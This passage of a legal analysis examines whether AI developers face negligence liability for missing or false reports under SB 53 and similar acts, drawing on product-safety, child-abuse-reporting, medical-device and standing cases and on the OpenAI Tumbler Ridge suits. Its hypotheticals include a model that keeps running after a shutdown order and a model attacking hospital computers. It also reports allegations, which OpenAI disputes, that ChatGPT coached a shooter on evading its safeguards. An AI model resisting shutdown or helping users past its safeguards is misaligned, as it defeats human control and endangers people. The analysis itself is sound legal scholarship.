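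The court also gave a reason that does not depend on the wording. Drake would have had to prove that, after a report from Honeywell, the Commission would have held a hearing, found a substantial hazard and ordered a remedy that prevented her injury. The judges thought this would require "speculation as to whether and how the Commission would have responded". They also noted that a company must report information suggesting that a defect *could* create a substantial hazard, but the Commission can order a remedy only if it finds that the product *does* present one. A legally required report could therefore properly have led to no remedy.

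Courts had disagreed about these suits. In *Young v. Robertshaw Controls Co* (1983), the manufacturer argued that Congress could not have meant to allow damages for breaking a mere disclosure rule, especially since the Commission could already impose penalties. The Northern District of New York let the injured person sue anyway, as did several other federal trial courts and the Minnesota Supreme Court. After *Drake*, federal appeals courts began rejecting such claims.

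Ronald Zepik, the plaintiff in the Seventh Circuit case *Zepik v. Tidewater Midwest, Inc.* (1988), dove into a friend's backyard pool in June 1983, struck his head on the bottom and lost the use of his arms and legs. He alleged that the companies that made the pool's ladder, pipes and wall panels had known about similar accidents and had not reported them to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The court rejected the claim. Had the claim gone to trial, Zepik would have had to show what the Commission would have done about pools already in the ground, and how this would have reached his friend's family before his visit.

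In *Reinheimer v. Honda Motor Co* (1992), owners of three-wheeled all-terrain vehicles sought compensation for financial losses because the manufacturers had not told the Consumer Product Safety Commission how dangerous the vehicles were. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected the claim on statutory grounds alone. Congress had created a remedy for violations of rules and orders and had left state law in place, but it had provided no remedy for violations of the act itself. The court did not discuss causation, and it left open whether someone could sue over the Commission's reporting rules.

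The textual reasons have little bearing on negligence claims against AI developers, because they concern only whether a particular federal statute itself allows injured people to sue. New York and Illinois have already settled that question for their acts by ruling out private suits, while preserving claims under other law. Even in *Drake*, the court did not reject the ordinary claims about the defective knob. It remarked that causation is fairly direct in such a case because the plaintiff need only connect the defect to the injury.

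The point about causation does apply to AI, because anyone who sues over a missing report has to say what the recipient would have done with it. In one respect an AI claimant is worse off than Drake, because the Commission could order a recall, whereas the New York and Illinois acts do not expressly let the agency that receives an incident report stop a model. The claimant would have to show that officials would have persuaded the developer to act, or would have passed the report to someone who could force it to.

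But defendants should not overstate what *Drake* decided. The court treated the difficulty of proving causation as evidence of what Congress intended. It did not find on the evidence that a report from Honeywell would have made no difference, and some plaintiffs might have had good evidence that it would. The court also noted that Congress could choose to allow such suits despite the difficulty.

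The opinion also contains figures that favor the plaintiff. From 1978 to 1984 the Commission's program produced nearly 800 recalls, covering some 140 million products, and the vast majority began with information that companies had to report, so regulators did act on these reports. But the figures do not show how many reports led to no action, and without that number a claimant cannot say what would probably have happened if a company had filed one more.

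Companies also left many hazards unreported. Griffin (1987), in *Swenson v. Emerson Electric Co*, a law review note on the Minnesota case, cites the Commission's count that only five of the 25 most serious hazard files it opened in 1983 came from required reports. The Commission complained of widespread underreporting. A defendant could instead conclude that regulators usually find out about the worst hazards without the company's help. That would defeat a claim only if the regulators found out early enough to prevent the injury, and the count does not show when they found out.

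### What California's legislators expected of transparency

The record of SB 53 seems at first to contradict the view that publication changes nothing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill relied on transparency "as the means of ensuring safety and accountability". Legislators would probably not have required the documents if they had thought the documents would have no effect on safety.

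A disclosure law can make the public safer without giving any one victim a claim. Suppose ten people a year would be hurt if developers published nothing, and nine if they published everything the law requires. Preventing one injury in ten may well justify the law. If developers publish nothing and ten people are hurt, publication would have spared one of them, but perhaps nobody can tell which one. Each victim can show only a 10 percent chance that publication would have prevented their injury, and courts normally require more than 50 percent, so all ten lose.

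Senator Scott Wiener, SB 53's author, also had purposes other than preventing particular injuries. When he announced the expanded bill in July 2025, he said that turning the leading developers' voluntary commitments into law would build trust and give competitors a level playing field. His September statement to the committee covers frameworks, incident reports, whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, but does not mention compensation for injured people.

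The committee listed thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to meet objections, and none of them deleted a right to damages. Winshell reported that California had traded away liability provisions, and the closest match on the committee's list is the cut in the state's maximum penalty. As far as the list shows, the bargaining was over what a developer might owe the state.

Some other concessions make causation harder to prove because they removed people who might have acted on the information. Developers would originally have had to publish their assessments of risk from models they use internally, and outside researchers or journalists might have noticed something alarming in them. Now only the state receives summaries. The concessions also removed the independent audits that would have started in 2030. The vetoed SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to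 issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks and set standards for audits. An injured person could have argued that the board would probably have read a warning and known what to do with it.

### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The argument works well for a late document that nobody would have used in the meantime. It also works when the injury happens before the deadline. Suppose a California developer discovers a critical safety incident on May 1 and reports it on June 1, although the law gave it 15 days. If the same fault injures a second person on May 10, the late report did not cause that injury, because a punctual developer could have waited until May 16. The late report could have caused the injury if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, because the developer then had only 24 hours to alert an authority.

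The view also holds for information that the people who need it already have. Congress accepted this in the Consumer Product Safety Act, which excuses a company from reporting a defect if the company knows that the Consumer Product Safety Commission already has adequate information about it. SB 53 similarly lets a developer put the contents of its transparency report in a system card, the longer technical document that many companies publish with a new model. A developer that uses a system card this way doesn't violate the law by omitting a separate report.

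Failing to report a safeguard that was in place is also usually harmless. If a developer runs a filter against requests for help with weapons but forgets to describe it in its report, the filter works just as well, and someone who gets past it would have done so anyway. To show otherwise, a claimant would have to argue that the missing description would have revealed a weakness in the filter and that somebody would have responded to it.

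Breaches of purely formal filing duties are the easiest cases for the defendant, but even they can occasionally contribute to harm. A state official who learns that a model is attacking a hospital's computers might lose a day because the developer's disclosure statement lists a contact who left the company a year ago. If the developer could have stopped the attack within an hour of a phone call, the outdated form caused some of the damage, though a court might still decide that this harm falls outside the scope of liability.

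In that example, a correct form would have spared the hospital even though it would not have changed the model. Posting a document does not alter a model, but this shows that failing to publish injured no one only if no one would have acted on the document. Whether anyone would have acted is a question of fact, and the answer will sometimes favor the claimant. Courts have held companies liable for keeping quiet about a danger when a warning would have led someone to prevent the harm.

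Suppose a developer's tests show that its model sometimes keeps running when ordered to shut down, and the developer leaves this result out of its transparency report. An electricity company has a written rule against using any model that has failed such a test. The company doesn't know about the failure and connects the model to its network. The model keeps running after an order to stop, and the resulting blackout injures people. The company's rule is good evidence that it would have rejected the model if the developer had published the result.

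The developer might also have acted differently if it had expected to publish the result. Managers who would be embarrassed to announce a failed test may repair the model first. This is harder to prove, because the acts allow a developer to publish a bad result and release the model anyway. A claimant would need something like an email in which a manager wrote that the company could not publish the result until it fixed the problem.

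## The view that silence can cause physical harm

Injured people have brought real claims similar to the invented example of the electricity company that would have rejected a model after a failed shutdown test. They argue that withholding information causes an injury when an identifiable person should have received it, would probably have acted on it, and would have prevented the harm by acting. On this view, withholding a document can cause harm even though the document changes nothing by itself. Similarly, a landlord who removes a smoke alarm may have to compensate a tenant who would have woken up and left, even though the alarm would not have put out the fire.

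Courts have accepted this argument in some fields and rejected it in others. The difference depends only partly on how well claimants could prove what the intermediary would have done if the defendant had spoken. Some claimants lost because the defendant had no legal duty to speak for their benefit, so their evidence about causation did not affect the outcome.

### Doctors and bystanders who did not report child abuse

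Claimants often start with the Supreme Court of California's *Landeros v. Flood* (1976). According to the complaint, a mother took her 11-month-old daughter, Gita Landeros, to a San Jose hospital in April 1971 with a leg that someone appeared to have twisted until it broke. The mother had no explanation. The girl also had bruises all over her back and a healing skull fracture, which the physician, A. J. Flood, missed because he did not X-ray her whole skeleton. He sent her home, where her mother and her mother's partner beat, bit and burned her so badly that she was likely to lose the use of her left hand.

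California law required doctors to report injuries of this kind to the police and the juvenile probation department. The girl's lawyers alleged that these agencies would have investigated and kept her in protective custody until she was safe. On July 1, nine weeks after the missed report, a doctor at a different hospital recognized the abuse and reported it immediately, and the authorities took her into custody. This is unusually strong evidence of what an intermediary would have done, because it involves the same child.

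The trial court dismissed the case, and the state supreme court unanimously revived it. The judges had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so they held only that the girl was entitled to try to prove that a report in April would have saved her. Flood argued that the parents' later violence broke the connection between his mistake and her injuries. The court answered that the danger of renewed violence was what made it careless to send her home. It also let her invoke section 669 of the Evidence Code, the provision on negligence per se that would govern a claim under SB 53.

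The court held that Flood had violated the reporting law only if he actually saw the injuries and concluded that someone had inflicted them on purpose. If he carelessly missed the abuse, the girl would have to rely on ordinary malpractice law and argue that a competent doctor would have taken the X-rays. SB 53 has a similar gap. Its deadline for reporting a critical safety incident runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never investigates may never owe a report. Someone injured as a result would have to argue that a careful developer would have investigated.

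Most states that have considered the question disagree with California. In *Perry v. S.N. and S.N.* (1998), decided by the Supreme Court of Texas, the parents of two children sued three friends of the couple who ran a day care center. The parents alleged that the friends had watched the husband abuse children there in 1991 and told nobody. The court took these allegations as true, but in 2017 prosecutors dropped the criminal case against the couple and acknowledged their innocence. Texas requires anyone with cause to believe that a child is being abused to report it, and the parents argued that a report would have closed the center.

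The court agreed that the children belonged to the group the law protected and had suffered the kind of harm it was meant to prevent, but it refused to apply negligence per se. One reason was that a reporting law "places a fourth party between the defendant and the plaintiff", the agency that receives the report. The abuser was the third party, and the judges knew of no Texas case that had applied the doctrine when two independent actors came between the defendant and the plaintiff. They did not treat this as decisive.

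The court also thought it unfair to make bystanders pay. A person who merely learns of a crime generally has no duty under tort law to stop it, so awarding damages for violating the statute would have created a new liability. The statute's phrase "cause to believe" gives people little guidance when the signs are ambiguous. The legislature had also treated silence as far less serious than abuse. The alleged abuser faced five to 99 years in prison, while a person who failed to report him faced at most six months in jail and a $2,000 fine. The court did not want that person to owe damages for everything the abuser did. It cited decisions from eight other states that had refused to treat a failure to report as negligence per se, and contrary decisions from three, including California.

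*Perry* would weaken an AI claimant's case less than its result suggests. Unlike a bystander, a frontier developer built the model, sells access to it, and already owes ordinary care to people whom the model might physically injure. The AI acts also list the events that a developer must report, which gives it more guidance than the phrase "cause to believe". The reasoning about the fourth party still applies when a criminal uses a model to hurt someone, because both the criminal and the agency stand between the developer and the victim. If the model attacks a hospital's computers by itself, only the agency stands between them.

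### Misleading letters of recommendation

Two decades after deciding *Landeros*, the Supreme Court of California considered what duties people owe when they choose to speak, in *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997). A 13-year-old girl alleged that the vice principal of her school in Livingston had molested her in his office. Officials in three other school districts had earlier written him glowing recommendations even though, she alleged, they knew of complaints of sexual misconduct with students. Two of those districts had pushed him to resign. One official wrote that he "wouldn't hesitate to recommend" the man for any position, and another recommended him "without reservation".

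The officials sent the letters to a college placement office, on forms stating that prospective employers would see them. The girl alleged that the Livingston district relied on the letters when it hired him. The court let her sue the former employers for fraud and negligent misrepresentation. She had never seen the letters, but it was enough that Livingston had relied on them and that its reliance had put her in danger. The court took this rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, and limited it to cases where the false statement leads to physical injury.

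The officials pointed out that their letters did not deny the complaints. The court replied that their unconditional praise implied the man was safe around female students, which made the letters misleading half-truths. The officials could have avoided liability by disclosing everything or by writing a "no comment" letter that only confirmed the dates of his employment. Saying nothing would ordinarily have been lawful, since California does not impose liability for mere silence unless the people involved have a special relationship.

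The girl also sued, as in *Landeros*, over the officials' failure to report the earlier misconduct to the authorities, and lost that claim four to three. The majority read the reporting law as protecting only children in the care of the person who had to report. She attended school in a different district, so the law did not protect her from these officials' silence.

Justice Joyce Kennard, writing for the three dissenters on this point, noted that the legislature had declared that its purpose was to protect children from abuse, without limiting this to certain children. She reasoned that if the officials had filed reports, it was reasonably probable that the man would have faced prosecution or lost his teaching credential, and Livingston would never have hired him. The majority did not dispute this. The girl's claim over the letters survived but her claim over the missing reports failed,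 even though both concerned the same officials and the same concealed complaints. A better account of what the authorities would have done would not have saved the second claim.

### Device makers that did not report injuries

A medical device manufacturer must notify the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it learns that one of its products may have caused a death or serious injury. Patients have a particular reason to sue over missing reports, because federal law blocks most state-law claims about the design or labeling of a device that the FDA approved after its most thorough review. A patient may have little left to sue over except the manufacturer's failure to do what federal law required.

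Richard Stengel had a Medtronic pump that delivered pain medication into his spine through a catheter. A mass of inflamed tissue formed at the catheter's tip and left him paralyzed. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), he and his wife alleged that Medtronic had learned of this danger and had not told the FDA. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim, reasoning that Arizona law requires manufacturers to warn of dangers and that reporting to the FDA can be part of that duty when a manufacturer cannot easily warn patients directly.

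Judge Paul Watford, in a concurring opinion that several colleagues joined, explained that the Stengels would still have to prove that a proper report would have reached Stengel's doctors in time to prevent the injury. The FDA publishes many of these reports in a database, so the information could have reached the doctors without any decision by the agency about the pump. This makes the claim easier to prove than the one in *Drake*, which depended on what a regulator would have ordered. But it requires evidence that doctors read such reports or hear about them from someone who does.

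A California appeals court followed *Stengel* in *Coleman v. Medtronic* (2014). The patient's surgeon had used Medtronic's Infuse bone graft in his spine in a way the FDA had not approved. The court let the patient proceed on the theory that Medtronic had failed to report other patients' injuries. In both cases the judges ruled on the complaint, before anyone had tested whether a report would have changed a doctor's decision.

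The Arizona Supreme Court then rejected the Ninth Circuit's reading of Arizona law in *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018), which concerned another of the company's pain pumps. The court accepted that a manufacturer may warn a patient through the patient's doctor, who has a duty to look after the patient, but the FDA has no obligation to pass a report on to anyone. The court therefore held that Arizona law does not require a manufacturer to report injuries to the FDA. Only federal law imposes that duty, and patients cannot sue under state law to enforce it. Under this ruling, a patient's claim would fail even with evidence that the doctor checked the FDA's database daily.

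That last step comes from the US Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). Patients who claimed that bone screws in their spines had injured them sued a consultant that had helped the manufacturer get the screws onto the market. They alleged that the consultant had misled the FDA about the screws' intended use, and that the FDA would not have let the manufacturer sell them if it had known the truth. The Court held that federal law barred the claim. The FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and it needs freedom to decide when to use them. If juries could also punish companies for deceiving the FDA, companies might overwhelm the agency with documents it did not want.

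Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but emphasized causation. The patients' case depended on guessing what the FDA would have done with accurate information. He would have taken a different view if the FDA had already found that the company had defrauded it and had removed the screws from the market, because a court could then have relied on the agency's actual decision. Gita Landeros had this type of evidence, because the authorities had already responded to a report about her.

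### What a patient must prove about a missing warning

Courts have the most experience with silence in cases about product warnings. The person owed the warning is usually a customer or a doctor, who can testify about what they would have done if warned. Such testimony is easy to doubt after an injury, because patients who have suffered badly tend to believe they would have refused the treatment, and doctors may be reluctant to admit that they recommended something they should have avoided.

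The California Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024). Michelle Himes said she suffered brain damage and memory loss from electroconvulsive therapy, which treats severe depression by passing an electric current through the brain. She sued the machine's maker, Somatics, for failing to warn her doctor adequately. In California, the maker of a prescription drug or device ordinarily has to warn the doctor rather than the patient. A federal trial court ruled against Himes because she had no evidence that a stronger warning would have changed her doctor's decision to recommend the treatment. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit asked the California Supreme Court whether state law required such evidence.

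The California court held that a patient can win even if the doctor would still have recommended the treatment after receiving a stronger warning. The patient must then prove that the doctor would have passed the warning on, and that a prudent person in the patient's position would have declined the treatment despite the doctor's recommendation. The jury must consider how ill the patient was and what alternatives existed. This standard keeps the patient's hindsight from deciding the case, but it can be hard to meet, because a prudent person with life-threatening depression might accept a serious risk of memory loss.

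The decision helps claimants because it recognizes that an intermediary can prevent harm just by relaying information. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to advise patients on their medication, and the developer does not disclose that the model often overlooks dangerous combinations of drugs. It might be enough for an injured patient to show that the hospital would have told patients about the problem and that a prudent patient would then have checked the advice with a pharmacist, even if the hospital would have kept using the model. Some states go further and presume that people would have heeded a warning.

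### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In October 2022, after a hearing, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, found that a regulator would have saved lives by acting on information Boeing had not disclosed. None of the cases discussed above includes such a finding.

Boeing had added software to its 737 MAX that could push the airplane's nose down automatically. Two Boeing pilots deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that sets pilot training requirements for new airplanes, concealing that the software could operate at low speeds. The FAA's report on training therefore did not mention the software, and neither did the manuals that airlines gave their pilots. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people.

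In 2021 Boeing admitted the deception in an agreement with the Justice Department that let it avoid trial on a charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. The victims' families objected that prosecutors had not consulted them. They had a right to be consulted only if the passengers counted as crime victims, which the law defines as people "directly and proximately harmed" by a federal crime. The Justice Department argued that the link between the lie and the crashes was too remote.

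O'Connor heard expert witnesses and sided with the families. He found that if Boeing had told the truth, the FAA would have required more demanding training, foreign airlines would have followed its requirements, and the pilots would have known how to respond when the software activated. He concluded that without Boeing's crime, the 346 people would not have died. This causal chain is longer than the one in *Perry* because it passes through a regulator, foreign airlines and two flight crews.

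The FAA's later conduct also supports O'Connor's conclusion. When it allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, it knew how the software worked and required pilots to train for it in a simulator. But by then the agency had seen two crashes, and it might have been less strict about a new airplane with no accidents.

The ruling decided only whether the families had the rights of crime victims. It did not award damages, and O'Connor later declined to undo Boeing's agreement with prosecutors. He also did not have to address *Buckman*, because the families were invoking a federal statute. In the civil suits over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing had already accepted liability for compensation in 2021, on the ground that it had built an unsafe airplane. The families could therefore be compensated without proving what the FAA would have done. Claimants who can bring both claims will usually prefer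 one about a dangerous product to one about a deceived regulator.

### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then five students and an educational assistant at a local school, before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 after she described gun violence in her conversations, but had not told the police, and she opened a second account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

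Survivors and victims' families are suing OpenAI and Altman in federal court in California. Thirty plaintiffs joined at once, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants OpenAI to help pay for a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province may face an extra obstacle because its losses are purely financial.

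The suits allege negligence, and the victims and their families also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. The suits do not rest on a frontier AI statute, and SB 53 would have done little to help the plaintiffs. OpenAI decided in 2025, before the act took effect, not to call the police. Even now, a user who plans a shooting fits none of the act's categories of critical safety incident, and eight deaths are far below its threshold for a catastrophic risk.

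In these cases, a warning would have had to work through the police. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* describes the province's allegation that OpenAI's safety staff recommended notifying the police and that the company's leaders refused. If true, this is strong evidence that people at OpenAI saw the danger, but weaker evidence of what the police would have done. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*), referring to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which is investigating the shooting. To win, the plaintiffs must show that the call probably *would* have prevented it. They might ask officers how they handle such tips, whether they could lawfully have taken guns from the home, and whether anything they did in June would still have kept the shooter from getting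 a gun eight months later.

Officers who could answer these questions presumably work in British Columbia, and OpenAI wants the cases moved there. The company argued in September that the witnesses and records are in the province and that British Columbia's courts can compel evidence more easily (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). A move could therefore help the plaintiffs prove causation, although they chose to sue in California.

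They may never get that far, because OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss the suits on the ground that it had no duty to report the shooter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. OpenAI filed the motion weeks before an unredacted version became public on December 7, according to *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The motion was still pending then.

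If California law applies, *Randi W.* favors OpenAI on this point, because silence alone does not create liability without a special relationship. The plaintiffs need the court to treat the company's relationship with its users as special, or to find some other reason for a duty. OpenAI makes a similar argument in Florida, where a woman is suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company also says it could not have known what the shooter planned. That argument would be harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's own staff flagged the account.

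The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also complain about what ChatGPT told the shooter. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised her on evading its safeguards and on improving an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs quote selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. If the plaintiffs prove that ChatGPT's answers helped her carry out the attack, they will not need to show what the police would have done, because this part of their claim concerns OpenAI's product rather than its silence.

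### Which duties under SB 53 resemble these cases

The duty to alert an authority within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury most closely resembles the one in *Landeros*, because the developer knows of a specific danger and must contact someone who can intervene. Suppose a model has taken over a hospital's computers and the developer waits a week to tell anyone. Patients hurt on the sixth day could show how quickly the authorities contained similar attacks after a prompt warning. But the duty applies only to critical safety incidents, so it would not cover most dangerous users.

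The ordinary incident report, due within 15 days, looks more like a device maker's report to the FDA, but a claimant could not use the argument from *Stengel*, which depends on doctors learning about the report. Because California keeps incident reports confidential, the claimant would have to show that the Office of Emergency Services, or someone it contacted, would have acted.

A developer could also cite *Randi W.* and argue that the reporting duty does not protect people whom the same model injures later. The claimant has a good answer, because a report of child abuse can still help the child who was abused, whereas a report on most kinds of critical safety incident can protect only later victims. The developer would then have to argue instead that the reports exist to inform policy.

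*Buckman* should not block such a claim in its usual form, because it protects federal agencies from interference by state law, and the Office of Emergency Services is a state agency. That could change if California uses a provision of SB 53 that lets the office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. A claim that a developer had misled a federal agency would be much closer to the one the Supreme Court rejected in *Buckman*.

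A developer that sends the state a false summary of the risks from its internal models would be acting similarly to Boeing. But the FAA could set airlines' pilot training requirements, while SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over a model. It would therefore be harder to prove that an honest summary would have prevented an injury.

The transparency report can work like the warning in *Himes* when it covers a danger that customers could avoid. Businesses that build products on a model are roughly in the doctor's position, since they can reject the model or pass the warning on to their own users.

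The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk comes closest to the part of *Randi W.* that succeeded. A developer that praises its model's safety while hiding a failed test acts much like the officials who praised the vice principal. People who fell ill because their water company trusted that praise could argue that the company relied on a half-truth, even if none of them had heard of the developer. They could bring this claim without SB 53, but the act may still help them because it requires summaries of risk assessments from large developers, who therefore cannot issue the equivalent of a "no comment" letter.

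## The view that missing or false information is an injury in itself

Suppose the model sabotages nothing and none of the water company's customers fall ill, but a year later the company learns that the developer invented the test. The company could still complain that the developer owed it the truth, and that it paid for a tested model and got an untested one.

Courts treat a complaint about missing or false information very differently from a complaint about overpayment. The first alleges an *informational injury*, meaning that a person is harmed simply by not receiving information the law entitles them to. Plaintiffs can sometimes get into court on this basis, but they rarely win damages. Overpayment is an ordinary financial loss, and courts will compensate a buyer who relied on what the seller said, even if no accident happens.

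### Standing to sue over missing information

The idea of informational injury comes from the law of standing, which determines who may bring a case. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so plaintiffs there must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Standing settles only whether the court may hear the case, and the law under which the plaintiff sues determines whether they get any money.

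In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters complained to the Commission that the American Israel Public Affairs Committee was a political committee and therefore had to disclose its donors and campaign spending. The Commission disagreed and dismissed the complaint. The Supreme Court held that the voters had standing to challenge the dismissal because the law entitled the public to the information and it would help them evaluate candidates. The voters sought disclosure rather than damages, and federal election law expressly allowed people aggrieved by such a dismissal to go to court.

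A safety researcher who looks for a framework that a large developer never posted has a similar complaint. But none of the three acts lets the researcher sue, and even if one did, the natural remedy would be an order to publish the framework.

Once a company has filed a late report, a court may have no useful remedy to order. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a Chicago manufacturer had failed for years to file reports about its hazardous chemicals under a federal right-to-know law. It filed them all after an environmental group gave notice that it would sue, but the group sued anyway. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the missing reports had injured the group, because none of the remedies the group wanted would have helped it. Nobody disputed that the reports were late, so declaring them late would have been pointless. The penalties would have gone to the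 US Treasury. An injunction would not have helped because the group did not allege that the company was likely to miss more deadlines.

The transparency report that appeared ten days late raises the same difficulty. Once it is online, nobody needs a court to order its publication, and any penalty goes to the state. But if the delay led a customer to pay a laboratory $5,000 for information the report would have given it for free, a court could compensate that loss, provided some law gave the customer a claim.

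Legislatures sometimes set a fixed payment for each violation so that plaintiffs need not prove a loss. The Supreme Court limited this approach in *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016). Spokeo ran a website that compiled profiles of people, and its profile of Thomas Robins wrongly said that he was married, was affluent and had a graduate degree. Federal credit-reporting law allows $100 to $1,000 for a willful violation without proof of financial loss. The Court held that a plaintiff still needs a concrete injury, and said that an error such as a wrong zip code would be unlikely to hurt anyone. It sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, which later found that the errors about Robins were serious enough to count as a concrete injury.

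The Court went further in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had flagged 8,185 people as possible matches with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals because their names were similar to names on the list. The Court held 5–4 that the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over the inaccurate flag, but the other 6,332 could not. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that under this ruling a risk of future harm may be enough to seek an injunction but not damages.

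The class also complained that TransUnion had sent them the information about the list in the wrong format, in a separate letter without the required summary of their rights. The federal government argued that this was an informational injury. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) gives three reasons the Court disagreed. The plaintiffs had received the information, even though the format was wrong. The case also differed from *Akins*, which concerned a law that entitles every member of the public to certain information. Finally, the plaintiffs had not identified any consequence of the mistake, such as losing the chance to correct an error in their files.

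The frontier AI statutes resemble the law in *Akins* more than the one in *TransUnion*, because they require publication to everyone. That helps someone who cannot get a report at all, but does little for someone who complains that a developer put the right information in the wrong document. A cautious plaintiff would also explain what he or she wanted the report for, as the voters in *Akins* did. This brings back the question of what anyone would have done with the information, which an informational injury seemed to avoid.

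The dissenters in *TransUnion* would have let more people sue. Justice Clarence Thomas thought that people could sue over a violation of their individual legal rights without showing any further injury. Justice Elena Kagan would have kept the requirement of a concrete injury, but she expected the two approaches to differ only in highly unusual cases (Howe, 2021, *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit*). Even Thomas's approach would probably not help someone seeking damages for a missing transparency report, because he would still have required actual damage where a duty was owed to the whole community rather than to an individual.

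Article III does not bind state courts, so they can be more generous about who may sue. *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, an analysis by the law firm BCLP, suggested that lawyers would move cases without a concrete injury to states with looser standing rules. But plaintiffs there still need a law that lets them sue, and state legislatures can write an injury requirement into that law.

### The "Shine the Light" cases

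California did this in its "Shine the Light" law, which led to the closest existing match for a suit over an unpublished transparency report. If a business shares customers' personal information with other companies for direct marketing, a customer can ask which companies received it and what kinds of information they got. The business must also tell customers where to send such requests, for example through a link on its home page titled "Your Privacy Rights."

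David Boorstein joined a CBS sports website in about 2005 to play fantasy sports. In 2011 he sued because the home page had no such link. He wanted penalties of $3,000 per violation, for himself and for every Californian who had given CBS personal information. He admitted that he had never asked CBS what it did with his information.

In *Boorstein v. CBS Interactive, Inc.* (2013), the California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of Boorstein's case. The statute he sued under gives a claim to a customer "injured by a violation", and the court read these words as requiring an injury for every remedy in the law, including the penalties. It held that only customers who had asked for the information, or tried to, could have such an injury.

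Boorstein argued that he suffered an informational injury when he visited the website and the required text was missing. The court knew of no California case recognizing such an injury. It pointed to *Price v. Starbucks Corp.* (2011), in which an employee sued because his wage statement left out required items. The court in that case held that missing information was not enough without resulting harm.

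The judges also reasoned that the legislature wanted customers to learn who was buying their data, and required businesses to post an address only so that customers could ask. The court quoted a federal judge who had called the loss of such an address "merely a procedural injury". A transparency report is different because the developer has to publish the information itself without being asked. Someone who cannot find a developer's summary of its risk assessments is missing what the legislature wanted the public to see. A missing contact address for the developer would be much closer to Boorstein's missing link.

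The court's other reasons apply to online publication more generally. The "Shine the Light" law sets penalties per violation, and the judges could see how to count unanswered requests but not how to count violations by day or by visitor when a web page lacks a link. The law also gives a business a complete defense if it corrects its answers to customers within 90 days. Legislators added this period because companies feared that people would use the law as a "liability trap". If customers could sue over a missing link without having requested anything, a company that had answered every request perfectly might still owe money to all its customers.

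The judges assumed in a footnote that a customer would have a claim if they wanted to make a request but could not because the business had hidden its contact details. The AI equivalent would be a customer who looked for a transparency report before buying access to a model and found none. This customer has a better complaint than Boorstein did, but no comparable right to sue.

Other courts reached the same result. Boorstein had already lost a federal case against the magazine *Men's Journal*, in which InfoLawGroup's *First Reported Shine the Light Suit Dismissed for Failure to State* (2012) identifies three theories of injury. In the Ninth Circuit's *Murray v. Time Inc* (2014), a magazine customer lost because he had not asked for the information and did not allege that he would have asked if he had known where to write. Suits against Condé Nast, Hearst and Rodale also failed on appeal.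 The rulings were very similar, and the one about Time even refers to a request to Hearst.

The Ninth Circuit never decided whether Murray had standing under Article III because he had failed to meet California's own injury requirement. His case shows why moving to state court may not help a plaintiff who only wanted to enforce a rule about a website.

### Customers who pay for safety they do not get

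A buyer who pays more because of a false statement has lost money, which is a more familiar kind of injury. *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011) involved people who had bought locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The California Supreme Court held that, even though the locks worked, the buyers had lost money if they relied on the label and would not otherwise have bought them. They could therefore sue under the state's unfair competition law, which requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Boorstein's claim under the same law failed because he had lost neither.

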